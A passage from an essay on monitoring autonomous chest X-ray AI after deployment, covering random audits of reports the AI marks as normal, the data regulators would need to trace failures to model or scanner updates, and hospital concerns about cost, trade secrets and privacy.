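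One such product, from the company Oxipit, has a European CE mark, which allows its sale. UK law currently prohibits this use because it requires a human operator to sign off each report. In studies with thresholds set for autonomous reporting, sensitivity was above 99%, but specificity was only 28% to 67%. An AI set that way would report between about a quarter and two-thirds of the normal X-rays and leave the rest to radiologists.

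Hospitals now check quality partly through discrepancy audits, which compare the original report with a later reading. If no radiologist reads the X-rays that the AI calls normal, hospitals can no longer audit them this way. The paper proposes that radiologists report a random sample of these X-rays. According to the paper, incident reports are not enough because people report so few problems with medical devices.

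Random audits are a good safeguard, but a small one could miss a fault on a single scanner. Say that 0.2% of the X-rays reported as normal really show disease, and that an update raises this to 2% on one of a hospital's ten equally busy scanners. The overall rate becomes

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38%

In a random sample of 1,000 X-rays, the expected number of missed cases would rise from 2 to about 4, which could well be chance. In a sample of 500 from the affected scanner, the number would rise from 1 to 10. Since nobody knows beforehand which scanner will be affected, the hospital would have to read 500 from each, or 5,000 in all. To reduce the work, it could read that many only after an update to the model or a scanner, and fewer at other times.

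Mixing the audited X-rays into the ordinary worklist would hide the AI's answer from the radiologists. It would also help keep them from losing their sense of what is normal, which the paper says may happen when radiologists see only abnormal images.

### The data a regulator would need

An audit like this can show that a device has become worse on one scanner, but a regulator needs more information to find out whether an update changed what the device relies on.

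| Data | What it would show in the example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's version, in every incident report and every set of results | Whether the missed cases came from the updated version | Staff often don't know which version they are using |
| Results for each scanner and its software release | That the fall began when one scanner stopped printing the label | Few confirmed diagnoses per scanner |
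| A working copy of the old version | Whether the old version would have missed the same patients | Somebody has to store and maintain it |
| A shared test set, with and without the label | That the label changes the new version's answers, before any patient is harmed | Developers could train on the images if they had access |

The first two would take little effort if software filled them in automatically. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing failures of clinical AI, includes the verified version, its release date and any local settings among the facts that investigators should establish. Under the framework, investigators should also check whether the hospital has logs of the outputs and of what users did, and whether existing monitoring should have caught the event. If they can't reconstruct what happened, they should consider whether that is itself a weakness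 in how the hospital governs its AI.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to their training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use a device. They also want manufacturers to check whether similar patients get similar results. In their example, a skin cancer model responds to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, so it mistakes more harmless moles for cancer in paler patients. Comparing pairs of patients who differ only in something medically irrelevant tests what a model relies on, though they call it a test of stability. Of their proposals, this is the most likely to reveal the label before a scanner upgrade removes it.

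The manufacturer could keep the old version and run it on request, and an independent body could hold the test images and return only the results, so the regulator wouldn't need to hold either. That body would need to replace some of the images regularly so that developers don't become familiar with them.

### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Hospitals worry mainly about cost. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations, answered the FDA's request in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). According to the trade magazine 24x7, the association urged the agency to focus on higher-risk devices, fit new requirements into existing rules, and address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules for generative AI devices could delay patients'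 access to useful products and discourage investment.

These are good reasons not to ask every small hospital for a full audit of every device, but weaker reasons to leave the version number out of an incident report. Missing information also hurts hospitals, which have to investigate each unexplained rise in errors alone, even though another hospital may already have found the cause.

Manufacturers can reasonably object that reports containing training data or copies of the model would expose trade secrets, but a version number and a table of results by scanner reveal little about how a company built its product. Regulators can also receive information in confidence. Public results need more care, because a device used on sicker patients can look worse than a competitor that is no better.

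Privacy is a larger obstacle to sharing images than to sharing counts. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for monitoring generative AI in health, but notes that separate data systems and privacy requirements can limit monitoring across organisations. A hospital could send only monthly totals for each scanner and version, combining months when the numbers are so small that they might identify a patient. Sharing a set of images requires permission and careful removal of identifying details without deleting the labels under study.

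Regulators could sensibly start by requiring reports to include the version and scanner for all devices that change after release. Retained old versions and independent test sets cost more, and requiring them is most justified where a manufacturer updates a device often or no clinician checks its answers.
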